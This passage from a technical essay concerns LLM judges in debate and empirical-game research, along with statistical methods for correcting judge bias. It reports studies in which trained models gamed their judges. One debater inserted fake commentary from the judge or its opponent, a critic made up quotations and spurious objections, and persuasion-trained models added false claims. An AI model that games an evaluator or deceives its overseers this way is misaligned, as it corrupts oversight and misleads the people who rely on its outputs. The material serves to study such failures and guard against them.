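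$$P_n(r)=\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

The first term is the chance that no draw beats the candidate, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse. With 50 answers and $n=10$, the top answer gets 18% of the probability and the top ten answers get 89%.

The procedure works backwards from the end of the debate. For each answer, the critic's best-of-$m$ distribution gives the most probability to the critiques that lead to the lowest judge scores. The answer's value is the average judge score under that distribution. The proposer's best-of-$n$ distribution then gives the most probability to the answers with the highest values, and the proposer's accuracy is the probability that the chosen answer is correct. A rebuttal adds another step of the same kind.

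#### Win rates up, accuracy down

With no critic, selection on the programming problems raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, because the judge was picking wrong programs that looked right. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so whether a weak judge improves or reduces accuracy can depend on the kind of question.

Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on both the programming problems and the Lean proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy again on the programming problems and the puzzles. More text alone doesn't explain these gains, because a lone proposer given a thinking budget as long as the longest full debate improved but still did worse than the debates.

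Lean was the exception, because the rebuttal lowered accuracy there while the win rate rose even more, and extra thinking helped more than debate did. The prompt forbade the proposer to concede in its rebuttal, so the judge may have believed confident defences of broken proofs, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

#### A critic that didn't need to try harder

Surprisingly, optimising the critic made almost no difference. A proposer chosen to survive the best of ten critiques was about as accurate, within the margin of error, as one chosen to survive ordinary critiques. Optimising the rebuttal made almost no difference either.

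Suppose the judge receives one correct program and one wrong program, and the critic can attack each in three ways.

| | No critique | After each of three critiques | Average critique | Strongest critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Wrong program | 0.80 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Without a critic, the proposer picks the wrong program. An average critique already puts the correct one ahead, so the strongest critique widens the gap but doesn't change the choice.

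The experiment's "ordinary" critic was also stronger than it sounds, because an answer's value was averaged over all 50 critiques. A follow-up analysis posted beneath the study found that this averaging had a large effect, while shifting weight towards the harshest critiques had little, except on the programming problems with a rebuttal. A proposer in training would normally face one critique at a time and get a much noisier signal.

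The overall result also hides differences between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped because it could find an input on which the program failed. On one of the other five, no critic found such an input, and optimising the critic made the proposer less accurate.

In one of the five, a walker starts at the centre of a star with $N$ arms of $M$ points each and moves to a random neighbouring point each step. The program has to compute the average number of steps the walker takes to visit every point. Sonnet had guessed a formula from the single sample answer. One critique contained checks of several small cases, each of which concluded that the formula was right, and the proposer's win probability was 0.59. Another critique claimed that the answer for two arms of one point each was 4, whereas the formula gives 6, and the win probability fell to zero.

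The program does fail on that input, but the right answer is 5. The walker reaches the first point in one step and takes four more on average to reach the other. The winning critique reached the right verdict through wrong arithmetic, and the judge gave it full credit. A critique that made an equally confident mistake about a correct program might have won too.

#### How far the result reaches

The general pattern held when the team tried other debaters (GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2), other judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 12B), and 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Letting the Qwen judge reason before answering, with eight votes per transcript, raised the lone proposer's accuracy on the programming problems but changed little else.

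Arcadia Alignment gives three reasons its null result may not rule out a benefit from a better critic. The estimates get noisier as the selection gets stronger, because a few answers and critiques carry most of the weight, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The benefit might also appear only once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary critic, and selection from 50 answers may be too weak for that. Finally, the debaters couldn't reason in private, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious of them.

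The team also acknowledges that training may favour universal tricks and that its method can't detect them. This limit matters particularly for empirical games, because PSRO selects an instruction by its average payoff over many motions, while the tree selects answers to one question at a time. A trick that works on every motion therefore has an advantage in PSRO that it doesn't have in the tree.

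### Agents trained on a judge's scores

Training changes the model, so it can produce behaviour that no prompt would have. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained agents on GPT-4's ratings of Zhou and colleagues' simulated social encounters. It used only the goal-completion rating, from 0 to 10, because that rating had agreed best with human ratings.

The agents were versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. In the first kind of training, Mistral imitated highly rated conversations between two GPT-4 agents. In the second, it imitated the top-rated fifth of its own conversations. The best agent received both kinds of training, in that order. GPT-4 and human annotators then rated 28 conversations per agent, taken from 14 difficult scenarios. GPT-3.5 played the other character in every conversation.

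| Agent | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Trained on both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |

GPT-4 rated the best agent almost as highly as itself, but human annotators placed it about a point behind GPT-4. The agent's gain over the untrained model was 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings and 1.40 in the human ratings, so a little over half of the apparent improvement was real. GPT-4 also ranked the agent trained only on GPT-4's conversations above GPT-3.5, while the human annotators ranked it below.

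These figures are rough because there were only 28 conversations per agent, and the human ratings of the best agent and GPT-4 didn't differ significantly. Selection may also not be the main cause of the gap between GPT-4's ratings and the human ratings, since most of it appeared when Mistral was trained to imitate GPT-4. GPT-4 may favor text that resembles its own, but it overrated its own conversations by only 0.64, so that bias can't easily explain a gap of 1.42. Perhaps Mistral learned the features that raise GPT-4's ratings better than the ones that make a conversation succeed.

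In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models compete for simulated audiences. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions of each item, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people, commented on both and voted. The model then learned to write the version the majority preferred. In the variant reported below, it also learned to predict the comments. El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for false claims.

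| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Texts with false claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading text became more common in most cases, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. The exception was Llama's posts about the news, where false claims became rarer. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour increased in both models.

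Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly its win rate with the simulated audience. The judged payoff was therefore an accurate measure of persuasion, but not of honest persuasion, because the audience read only the pitches and had no product description to compare them with.

However, false claims can explain only a small part of the increase in wins. They rose by 0.3 percentage points in Llama's sales pitches, while its win rate rose by 5.9 points. Even if every extra false pitch had turned a loss into a win, most of the gain would have come from something else. The effect is also smaller than the headline figures suggest. For example, the 189% increase in disinformation for Qwen is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Still, an analyst who looked only at the payoffs would not have detected the increase in false claims.

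### Training both sides of a debate

An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained models to debate questions about stories that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. Encouragingly, the judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at beating other versions of themselves. However, the judge was itself a trained model. Each debater also had to defend an assigned answer, so the study couldn't show whether training leads a debater to choose better answers.

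Kenton and colleagues addressed that question with the debates between Alice and Bob described earlier. Both debaters were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. For comparison, they trained one version of Alice on the judge's votes with no opponent, and another on the correct answers.

When Alice trained without an opponent, her reward kept rising, but her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. She learned to add commentary that appeared to come from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such commentary 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

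With Bob in the game, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on correct answers. The gain of two percentage points over training without Bob is modest, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate its certainty. They care more that accuracy didn't decline after its peak, since a developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning alone could postpone a decline, though it wouldn't explain the higher peak.

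In the same study, skill learned from the correct answers carried over only partly from the training problems to new ones, while skill at pleasing the judge carried over much better, especially when there were few training problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a search in an empirical game would favour strategies that exploit the judge over those that depend on knowing the subject, because a strategy's payoff is its average over many motions.

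Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in a separate account of the work that Alice's accuracy collapsed during training. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Even with a limit, by the end of training Bob rarely admitted that a solution was correct, although one version of his prompt included an instruction to do so. He sometimes pointed out real gaps in the reasoning and sometimes quibbled about the wording of the problem.

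Bob behaved worse with a weaker judge, one that could no longer reason before its verdict and had fewer than 50 words to explain it. He made up quotations from Alice's solution and claimed that she had misread the question. Giving Alice a rebuttal kept the judge more accurate and raised her own accuracy, but she also started writing in capital letters and making accusations. Kenton and colleagues mention a similar outcome in a concurrent project with smaller models and easier problems. The proposer's accuracy rose there too, while the critic won more and more debates with spurious objections.

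The training results and the Arcadia experiment seem to conflict on whether optimising the critic helps. In Arcadia's tree of debates, an ordinary critic was as good as an optimised one, but in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic, or worse. Both results can be true because Arcadia's proposer chose among 50 answers written before the selection began, while a proposer in training can keep changing until it finds whatever a fixed critic misses. PSRO lies somewhere between the two and lets both sides respond, so relying on a critic whose instructions never change would be unwise.

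### Whether an opponent protects the judge

Debate might protect against such strategies because each debater gains by exposing the other's tricks. If padding wins debates, the opponent has a reason to tell the judge that the speech is padded. We can test this with the earlier example, where concise speeches were better by 0.05 but the judge's 0.10 bonus for padding made padded speeches win by 0.05. We can add a third strategy, a concise speech that includes a complaint about padding, and assume that the complaint makes the judge withdraw the bonus but lowers the speaker's payoff by 0.02 because of the words it takes up.

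| Proposer (rows) against opposer (columns) | Concise | Padded | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Padded | +0.05 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Complaint | −0.02 | +0.03 | 0 |

At equilibrium, each debater is concise 30% of the time, pads 20% of the time (down from 100%) and complains 50% of the time. Each debater's regret under the target payoffs has fallen from 0.05 to 0.02. Some padding has to remain, because complaining carries a payoff penalty and no debater would accept it if the opponent never padded. The smaller the penalty, the less padding there is.

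The protection depends on how the judge treats a false complaint. In the table, complaining about a concise speech lowers the speaker's payoff by 0.02. If the judge believed that complaint too, and it raised the payoff by 0.03 instead, both debaters would complain in every debate, whatever the other had written. Padding would be gone, but the judge would be rewarding baseless accusations. A judge believed an attack without checking it both when Bob made up quotations and when the arithmetic about the random walk was wrong.

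So the judge has to be good enough to check what the opponent points out. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that debate improved on the baselines when the weaker judge was above a certain level of ability. This is encouraging for judges built on current models, though the threshold presumably rises with the difficulty of the question. Some biases may also be impossible for any opponent to correct. A debater can show that a quotation is false, but telling a judge that it favours the first speaker may not stop it from doing so.

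Researchers who train models through debate and analysts who solve games also need different things from an opponent. Kenton and colleagues keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so they can accept a dishonest Bob as long as Alice's answers improve. A game analyst publishes the strategies of both sides. If the critic's equilibrium strategy is to make things up, the analysis has failed for the critic, even if the proposer has become more accurate. The positive results from debate training therefore support only the proposer's side of an equilibrium.

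Both versions of the argument assume a zero-sum game. In a negotiation, the judge may credit both players with a beneficial trade they never made, and then neither has a reason to correct the error. A search would favour instructions that produce more transcripts the judge misreads in this way, perhaps friendly exchanges full of half-agreements, and both players' judged payoffs would rise together. The agents that Wang and colleagues trained also had no opponent with a reason to correct the judge, since their conversation partner gained nothing when GPT-4 gave the agents a lower score.

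Other researchers study text written to manipulate a judge, and such text can succeed. The cases here could arise without anyone intending to manipulate the judge.

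## Testing and correcting a judged payoff table

Swapping the speaking order and controlling for length remove known biases. A search may also exploit a bias that nobody has identified, so the analyst needs to check the payoff table as a whole. The cheapest checks need only more language-model calls, but human readers are needed for the most informative ones.

### Scoring the same table with other judges

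An analyst can have a second judge score the same transcripts, then build a second payoff table from those scores and solve it. This needs no new dialogues, and judging dialogues usually costs far less than generating them, as it did in Arcadia Alignment's debates.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) had three language models score the same table. The players were written strategy documents, and there was no dialogue. In each encounter, the dictator had 60 units and either split them equally with the recipient or took everything. A language model read both documents and applied the dictator's, so a strategy could treat recipients according to what they would do as dictator. Each of the nine strategies played dictator against all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

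The payoff for receiving $v$ units is $\ln(1+v)$. Sharing gives each side 3.43, and taking gives the dictator 4.11 and the recipient nothing. Changing one decision from sharing to taking therefore adds 0.68 to the dictator's total and subtracts 3.43 from the recipient's.

| Strategy | When it shares | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | With anyone that would share with it | 59.055 |
| Cooperation coalition | With cooperators that aren't too generous to others | 59.005 |
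| Chivalry | With anyone that would share with Generous | 57.651 |
| Conditional cooperator | With strategies that show a norm of reciprocity | 56.298 |
| Anti-exploiter | With strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 55.621 |
| Universalizability | With strategies whose copies would share with each other | 55.621 |
| Intelligence | With strategies whose decisions depend on the recipient | 52.864 |
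| Generous | Always | 48.076 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.432 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions behind these totals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it on 79 of them, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. Glass concludes that the decisions are largely independent of the judge. But Mirror leads Cooperation coalition by only 0.050, less than a tenth of the amount by which one changed decision alters the decider's payoff.

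Glass also computed the tournament's logit equilibria and found two when players respond strongly to payoffs. In the "enforcement" equilibrium, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each make up a third of the population. In the "protection" equilibrium, Mirror makes up 30%, Chivalry 19%, and Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous 17% each. Readers can use the published tables to work out what would happen if any one of the five disputed decisions were reversed.

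| Disputed decision | Leader if reversed | Equilibria if reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation coalition takes from Anti-exploiter | Anti-exploiter and Mirror tie at 59.055 | Anti-exploiter joins the enforcement equilibrium, with a quarter |
| Cooperation coalition takes from Universalizability | Universalizability and Mirror tie at 59.055 | Universalizability joins the enforcement equilibrium, with a quarter |
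| Chivalry takes from Conditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator, at 59.732 | The protection equilibrium breaks down |
| Conditional cooperator shares with Chivalry | Mirror | No change in who survives |
| Conditional cooperator shares with Intelligence | Mirror | No change in who survives |

Three of the five reversals change both the leader and an equilibrium. The protection equilibrium breaks down because it depends on Chivalry's refusal to share, which deters Conditional cooperator from taking from Generous. Without that refusal, Conditional cooperator would earn 6.98 per encounter in that population, compared with 6.87 for Mirror.

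At least one of these reversals follows from another judge's actual decisions. Sol differed from Opus on two decisions and from Fable on three. Opus and Fable differed from each other on five, so exactly one of them disagreed with Sol on each disputed decision. One of the two must therefore have had Chivalry share with Conditional cooperator. Whatever else that model disputed, its table puts Conditional cooperator first, rather than fourth as in the published table. Glass's broader conclusion is much safer, because Generous and Selfish stay well behind the leaders whichever way the five decisions go.

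The unanimous decisions need some caution too, because rescoring can't detect an assumption or a bias that all the judges share. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, sharing and taking are equally consistent with its text, because each copy does whatever the other would do. All three models chose sharing, which Glass defends as the author's likely intention. If that decision went the other way, Mirror would fall from first place to a tie for third.

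### Correcting the judge with a trusted subset

Human readers can detect a shared bias without reading every transcript. Suppose a judge gives side A the win in 62% of 1,000 debates between two strategies, and humans read 100 of these debates, chosen at random. They find that the judge wrongly favours A in nine and B in one, so it gives A a net eight extra wins per hundred. Subtracting eight points leaves a corrected win rate of 54%.

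Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the corrected rate, which in slightly different notation is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{e-b^2}{m}.$$

Here $p$ is the judged win rate over $n$ debates, $e$ is the share of the $m$ human-read debates that the judge got wrong, and $b$ is the judge's net error. The formula assumes that the two sets of debates are separate, but their overlap in this example makes little difference. The variance is $0.62\times0.38/1000+(0.10-0.08^2)/100=0.00117$, so the 95% interval is 54% plus or minus about 7 points. This interval includes 50%, so either side could be stronger, even though the judge's uncorrected interval, 62% plus or minus 3 points, was entirely above 50%.

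On a payoff scale from −1 to +1, the corrected entry is 0.08 ± 0.13. Even if every entry in a table were within that margin of its true value, the $2\epsilon$ bound would allow a regret of about 0.27.

The 100 human verdicts alone would have given a margin of about 10 points, so combining them with the judge's verdicts was as good as collecting about 110 more human verdicts. The benefit depends on having enough judged debates. Distinguishing 54% from 50% would take about 600 human verdicts without the judge, 520 with 1,000 judged debates, and 240 with 10,000.

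With many judged debates, the correction beats human labels alone when $e-b^2$ is less than $\theta(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the true win rate. If the sides are evenly matched, the judge must be wrong in less than roughly a quarter of debates. If one side truly wins 90% of the time, the limit falls to about 9%, because human verdicts then vary little.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, so that a useless judge has almost no influence. In large samples, the resulting estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone. With very few labels, it can be worse, according to earlier research cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). The software introduced in that paper requires at least 15 human labels before it reports results from a judge.

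#### One correction for the whole table

Reading 100 debates for every pairing is expensive, so it is tempting to measure the judge's errors once and apply the correction everywhere. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that permits this under one condition. They estimate how often the judge is right when A deserved to win, $q_1$, and when B did, $q_0$. The corrected win rate is

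$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

If the human readers in the example gave A 54 of the 100 debates, then $q_1=53/54$ and $q_0=37/46$, and the formula again gives 54%. The two methods differ when the analyst reuses these figures for another pairing. If the judge gives A 80% of the debates in the new pairing, subtracting eight points gives 72%, but the formula gives 77%. The formula is valid even if A is much stronger in the new pairing, as long as $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the same in both pairings.

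This method needs a more accurate judge than subtraction does. When the sides are evenly matched and $q_0$ equals $q_1$, it beats using human labels alone only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons and found none accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval questions.

Requiring the error rates to stay the same is a strong condition. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered exam questions with known answers. The figures below are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

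| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| One correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Separate corrections (PPI++) | +14.9 | −0.9 |

The shared correction made both comparisons worse. In biology it put the wrong model far ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The sum $q_0+q_1-1$, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by this sum, so a small mismatch between the models becomes a large error when the judge is weak. Separate corrections gave the right sign in biology but exaggerated the difference, and their confidence interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, narrowly excluded the true difference.

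This matters for payoff tables because their rows and columns differ in the features that affect judges, such as length and tone. In mathematics, Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judge assessed the two models, but the shared correction produced a false winner because the models were nearly tied. Strategies at an equilibrium are often nearly tied too.

An analyst who calibrates each pairing separately can skip those that don't affect regret. In the earlier example with 20 instructions per side, that still leaves 111 pairings. At 100 human readings per pairing, the total is 11,100 readings, which few projects could afford.

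#### Auditing instead of recalibrating

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a procedure that needs fewer trusted labels. They collect trusted labels for a small sample of one system's responses and fit a curve that predicts the trusted label from the judge's score. The fit can also account for response length. They then collect trusted labels for a small sample from each of the other systems and test whether the curve's average error on that system is zero. If it isn't, the analyst either fits a new curve for that system or makes no claim about its absolute score.

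The test of the method used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems, one of them deliberately unhelpful. With trusted labels for 5% of the responses, the method ranked 99% of the pairs of systems correctly, at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. In 50 runs, 95% confidence intervals based on the raw scores never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The audit flagged the unhelpful system, which the curve overrated by 0.31.

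However, the trusted labels came from GPT-5, which cost 16 times as much per label as the judge. The experiment shows that a cheap judge can be made to reproduce an expensive model's scores, but it would not have revealed a bias that both models share. Landesberg and Narayan recommend getting the trusted labels from human raters or real outcomes in actual use.

A small audit also has little statistical power. Suppose the judge misjudges a tenth of debates and overrates one side by five percentage points (0.1 in payoff), which is typical of the biases measured so far. An audit of 100 debates would miss this bias about two times in three. An audit of that size can therefore catch a strategy that badly fools the judge, but it can't settle a close contest. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* offers a compromise between one shared correction and hundreds of separate ones.

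The 2026 paper on boundedly bad judges includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of items. An analyst could group the pairings in a payoff table by strategy or by outcome, so that completed and abandoned negotiations can have different error rates.

Whatever the method, the human readers need to see debates between the strategies in the final equilibrium, not only those on the original menu.

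### Panels of judges

A panel reduces errors that differ from judge to judge, but it requires one call per judge for each transcript. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models from 2024 ranked each other's anonymous answers. The study combined their rankings with the Kemeny–Young method, which picks the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the judges' rankings. On one set of general questions, the combined ranking had an average correlation of 0.37 with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.31 for the best single judge and 0.02 for the worst.

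The correlations are low partly because the human ranking was a single overall order of the models, which needn't match the quality of their answers to any one question. They also depended on the method of combining the rankings, and instant-runoff voting gave a correlation of −0.15. For a debate with two sides, Kemeny–Young is a majority vote, so an analyst who needs a win rate should enter the share of votes in the payoff table instead.

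Discussion between judges can make their biases worse. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge score two answers, then defend or revise its scores over three rounds with a critic. They measured how often the verdict stayed the same after they swapped the answers, padded one of them, or claimed that most people preferred one. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged alone, 77% of its verdicts stayed the same after the swap. After one round of discussion, this fell to 70% when the critic was a copy of the judge and 59% when it was DeepSeek-V3. Further rounds barely changed these figures. Padding and the claim about popularity also changed more verdicts after discussion.

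Some of this may be random, since a longer discussion gives the judge more chances to change its verdict. The instructions also encouraged the critic to disagree, which could have led the judge to abandon correct verdicts. Even so, discussion offered less protection than one might hope. Ma and colleagues had better results with a "meta-judge", a model that reads several independent judgments. It was about as biased as a single judge when it picked one of them, and less biased when it wrote its own verdict.

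Independent voting is therefore a better default than discussion, but votes from different models are less independent than they appear. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ judges carry about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes its nine judges worth 2.18. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the correlation among ten open models was 0.21, which makes them worth 3.51. However many judges one added at those correlations, the panels could never be worth more than 2.6 and 4.9 independent judges.

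An analyst should calculate the margin of error from the number of debates, not the number of verdicts, because ten verdicts on each of 100 debates still give a sample of only 100 debates. A panel of judges also doesn't correct a bias that all its members share, such as a preference for long speeches. Combining their verdicts reduces noise but leaves the shared bias in place, which can make a biased result look more certain.

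### Resampling the table and solving it again

Errors in individual entries matter only if they change the solution, which the analyst can check most directly by solving many plausible versions of the table. To make each version, the analyst resamples each pairing's transcripts, as in Smithline and colleagues' bootstrap, and corrects the entries for a plausible set of judge errors, drawn based on the human-read subset. After solving a thousand versions, the analyst can report how often each strategy was in the equilibrium and how widely its share varied. This requires no new model calls, and a small zero-sum table takes a fraction of a second to solve.

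*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounted for both sampling error and judge error when it estimated how often items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. In each of 10,000 repetitions, it resampled whole papers, because pairs from the same paper aren't independent, and redrew the judge's error rates, which it had measured on 70 similar and 94 dissimilar pairs. An analyst of an empirical game should likewise resample whole motions if several debates share a motion.

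Ignoring the judge's errors can reverse the result. In the padding example, concise speeches truly win 52.5% of debates against padded ones, but the judge gives them only 47.5%. With 1,000 such debates, resampling only the transcripts would keep padding in the equilibrium about 94% of the time, which looks like strong support for the wrong style. Suppose humans then read 100 of the debates and find that the judge wrongly favoured the padded side eight times and the concise side three times. After accounting for this correction and its uncertainty, concise speeches are in the equilibrium about 75% of the time and padded ones 25%.

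In Glass's tournament, if each of the five disputed decisions independently had a one-in-three chance of being wrong, Mirror would lead alone 30% of the time, tie for the lead 37% of the time, and finish behind Conditional cooperator 33% of the time. The one-in-three chance is only a guess based on one dissenter among three judges, but these percentages summarize the tournament more fairly than a ranking to three decimal places.

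Judge errors with a common cause should vary together across versions of the table. If the analyst is unsure how much the judge favours length, each version should use one value of that bias for every entry. Drawing a separate value for each entry would let the errors partly cancel and make the equilibrium look more stable than it is. If the game has several equilibria, the solver may jump between them from one version to the next. The analyst can either keep the solver's starting point fixed or list all the equilibria for each version.

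Resampling accounts only for the errors the analyst includes. If human readers never saw a certain kind of debate, or the judge has a bias that the subset was too small to reveal, all thousand versions of the table will contain the same mistake.

### Regret according to a judge the search never used

A search selects strategies that its judge overrates, so an analyst can test the result with a second judge that was not used in the search, preferably one from another model family. After the search, the final strategies play new debates, and the second judge scores those debates. If the equilibrium has almost no regret under the first judge but a regret of 0.2 under the second, the strategies are probably overfitted to the first judge. When the payoff can be computed from known valuations, as in some negotiations, using the computed payoff is better than using a second judge.

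The closest evidence is that Wang and colleagues' trained agent improved much less in human ratings than in GPT-4's. People can also serve as the held-out judge in a game, but regret depends on every alternative strategy, so the number of debates they would have to read grows quickly with the number of strategies.

Noise inflates measured regret because regret is the largest gain among many alternatives. It inflates the measured lead of the winner of a search for the same reason. The analyst can avoid this by using half of the fresh debates to choose the best alternative and the other half to measure its gain.

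A held-out judge reveals less the more errors it shares with the first judge. In the earlier example of a search through 20 candidates, the winner's lead was 0.11 on fresh transcripts with the same judge, but only about 0.05 of it was real. If a second judge has equally large biases and their correlation with the first judge's is 0.5, it will measure a lead of about 0.08, which removes half of the exaggeration. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't eliminate shared errors, so using a judge from a different company is a reasonable precaution, but that judge may still share errors with the first.

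The held-out judge can also be wrong where the first judge was right, so high regret under the held-out judge is a reason to have people read the debates on which the two disagree. Those will usually involve only a few pairings. Once the analyst uses the held-out judge to choose new strategies, it is no longer held out, and the next check needs a new judge.

### What to report

The report should say whether the payoffs stand for the judge's approval, the verdict human readers would give, or the correct answer. It should name the exact version of the judge, give its prompt, and explain how its answers became numbers. It should also state how many dialogues and how many different motions each entry is based on, and where the strategies came from. Finally, it should state how many candidates the search tried, because a winner chosen from 200 candidates deserves more suspicion than one chosen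 from five.

A single percentage doesn't adequately describe the judge's accuracy. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates with confidence intervals, and whether the same correction was used for several models. A payoff table should report the error rates for each strategy, along with the number of human readings used to estimate them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against replacing error rates with a reliability statistic computed without trusted labels, because that statistic partly reflects which samples the judge scored.

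For the equilibrium itself, the useful figures are these:

- the payoff differences that decide it, next to the estimated error in those payoffs
- how often each strategy stayed in the equilibrium under resampling, and which errors the resampling included
- regret under a judge that took no part in the search, and which model that judge was
- any other equilibria found, and how the solver chose between them.

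Publishing the transcripts and every verdict, as Glass did for the tournament, lets others repeat the scoring with a newer judge. When a corrected payoff is as uncertain as 54% plus or minus 7 points, the report should say that the judge prefers side A but human readers may not.
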